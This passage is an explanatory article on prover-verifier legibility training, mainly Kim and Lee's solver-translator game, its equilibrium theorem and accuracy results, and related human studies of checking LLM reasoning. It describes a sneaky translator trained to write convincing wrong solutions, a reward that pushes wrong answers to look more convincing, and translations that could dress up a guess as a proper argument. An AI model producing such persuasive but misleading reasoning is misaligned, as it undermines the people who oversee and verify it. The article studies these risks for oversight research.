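Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the result into a legible solution. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and then fixed its parameters. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution. The translator must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong, a condition Kim and Lee call faithfulness.

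The translator plays a game much like the original one. In its faithful role, it tries to write a convincing solution that reaches the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it tries to write a convincing solution that reaches a wrong answer, and it sees the true answer so that it can avoid giving that answer. The verifier learns to tell solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.

Kim and Lee prove a theorem about the equilibria of this game, the situations in which no player can do better by changing strategy. The verifier commits to its strategy first, knowing that the translators will respond as well as they can. At every equilibrium, three things hold:

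- the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer;
- the verifier fully accepts every translation whose answer is right;
- the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

The converse also holds, in the sense that a translator and verifier with these properties can form an equilibrium.

The proof starts from the fact that the verifier can choose a strategy that makes no errors. At an equilibrium, it must therefore make none, at least on the solutions it sees. If some other wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky translator would gain by switching to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. Likewise, if the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could gain by changing it back.

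However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the translation, because a solution counts as right if its final answer is right. A verifier that could solve every problem by itself would satisfy the theorem's conditions without looking at the reasoning, and the translator could then copy the solver's tangled solution unchanged. The same is true of a similar theorem by Kirchner and colleagues. In practice, the pressure to explain comes from the verifier's inability to solve the problems alone, but the proof assumes a perfect verifier. This difference may help explain why a verifier as large as the prover didn't lead to legible solutions.

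### Almost no loss of accuracy

Kim and Lee used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the solver and translator, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as the verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models, and ran eight rounds of the game. They also ran their own version of the original game for comparison. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

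| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness only | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it changed about two answers in the whole test. The remaining loss was 0.1 percentage points, or one problem, compared with a loss of 34.7 points from the original game in the same setting.

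Keeping the accuracy was easy because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that only copied would also have scored 57.0%. Kim and Lee did not test on people whether the translations are easier to check, which is the important question. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

In one of their less reassuring examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver correctly calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version went from 126 to the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version contained nearly the same steps but gave the answer as 126. A person who checked only whether the answer followed from the last line would accept the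 wrong solution and reject the right one. A single example can't show how common this is, but it is the sort of result one would expect if the verifier could do the missing addition itself.

The verifier may have been too strong. It had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator and was a newer model, whereas the compute gap in the original experiment was about a thousandfold. But a smaller verifier may not solve the problem, since Kim and Lee saw only limited improvement in legibility with a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

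Their reward also has an odd effect on wrong answers. The translator gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores below the group average. If it keeps the answer and scores above average, it gets +V when the solver was right and −V when the solver was wrong, where V is now measured in standard deviations above that average. The minus sign is meant to discourage convincing translations of wrong answers. But V can't exceed about 1.7 in their groups of four, so a translation that keeps a wrong answer always gets more for scoring above average than the −2 it would get for scoring below. Training therefore favours making wrong answers a little more convincing than average, which matters because the solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems.

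The comparison with the original game has problems too. The translator benefits from all the reasoning in the solver's solution, while the prover in the original game had to write its final solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the tax. Letting the prover reason privately before writing would test this. Kim and Lee also changed several details of the original method and stopped it after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one. The 34.7 points are therefore not a reliable estimate of the original method's tax.

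### Small models and human readers

Both games use a small model in place of a human reader. The main evidence that this works is that people checked solutions more accurately when Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover against a small verifier. The result surprised them and covers only one kind of problem.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models, gave parts of them to two small models, and recorded how often the small models finished the problem correctly. Traces from more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to the small models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for usefulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness.

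On competition mathematics, small models were also much better at judging traces from the models that ranked high for usefulness. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts, even when a trace presented them clearly. A person with the opposite strengths, such as a chemist who is slow at algebra, might find different traces easy to check. The researchers note that their results may not apply to people.

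People's preferences are not a reliable guide either. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. Some solutions contained an error the researchers had inserted. The table gives results for three of the formats.

| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | Found the faulty step | Saw an error in a correct solution |
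|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Participants most often named the series of subproblems as the best format for critical evaluation, yet it was one of the worst for finding errors and produced the most false alarms. Each person judged only one solution per format in this part of the study, so the percentages are imprecise. But the gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is large, and it suggests that rewarding the solutions people like best could make errors harder to find.

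Much of the evidence from studies of people comes from easy tasks. Lim and colleagues used grade-school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) also used grade-school problems, although all 125 people in its analysis had taken mathematics beyond high-school level.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) used harder problems, at about the level of American high-school competitions. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers with and without the model's explanation. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference is about four judgements, which could easily be due to chance. Still, the study found no sign that the explanations helped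 people who could work on the problems themselves.

The rest of that study used language models as judges and bears directly on translators. Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations to be more structured, more formal or simpler, without changing the answers. All three styles made it harder to judge answers to grade-school problems, and their effects on competition problems were small and mixed. Comparing each solution with several others by the same model, and pointing out where they disagreed, did improve the judges' performance for all three models on both sets of mathematics problems.

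Kim and Lee sampled 16 solutions per problem for training but gave the translator only one at a time. With a single solution, the translator can rearrange the content but has little basis for flagging a mistake. A natural next step would be to give it several solutions and prompt it to report disagreements between them instead of hiding them.

### What a translation leaves out

A translation may also misrepresent how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward depends only on whether the answers match. If the solver guessed, the translator could write a proper argument for the guess.

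Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which concerns how the model reached its solution. Which one a reader needs depends on why they are reading. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can use a valid proof that omits the failed attempts. But someone checking a model for hidden aims needs the original reasoning, and a legible translation of it could give false reassurance.

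Translation, however, has the advantage that the solver's reasoning trace doesn't have to satisfy a verifier. This avoids the risks of rewarding a readable trace and keeps the trace available for monitoring. But the trace may still be hard to read, and a translator's summary of it would need its own check, which no proof checker can provide for ordinary prose.

The need for known answers also limits both methods. Training uses these answers to label the verifier's examples and to decide whether each solution fits its role. This works for arithmetic but not for an open research question or a legal argument. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write legibly about other problems, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this. They suggest that agreement between independent solutions might sometimes replace an answer key, though similar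 models can make the same mistake.

Even a known answer is an imperfect label, because faulty reasoning can lead to the right number. In the 2024 experiment, the verifier's training labels depended on the final number, while people had to judge the reasoning. Those two standards probably disagree only rarely on grade-school problems. But a problem that asks for a proof may have no final number to compare, and then someone has to check the steps before training can begin.
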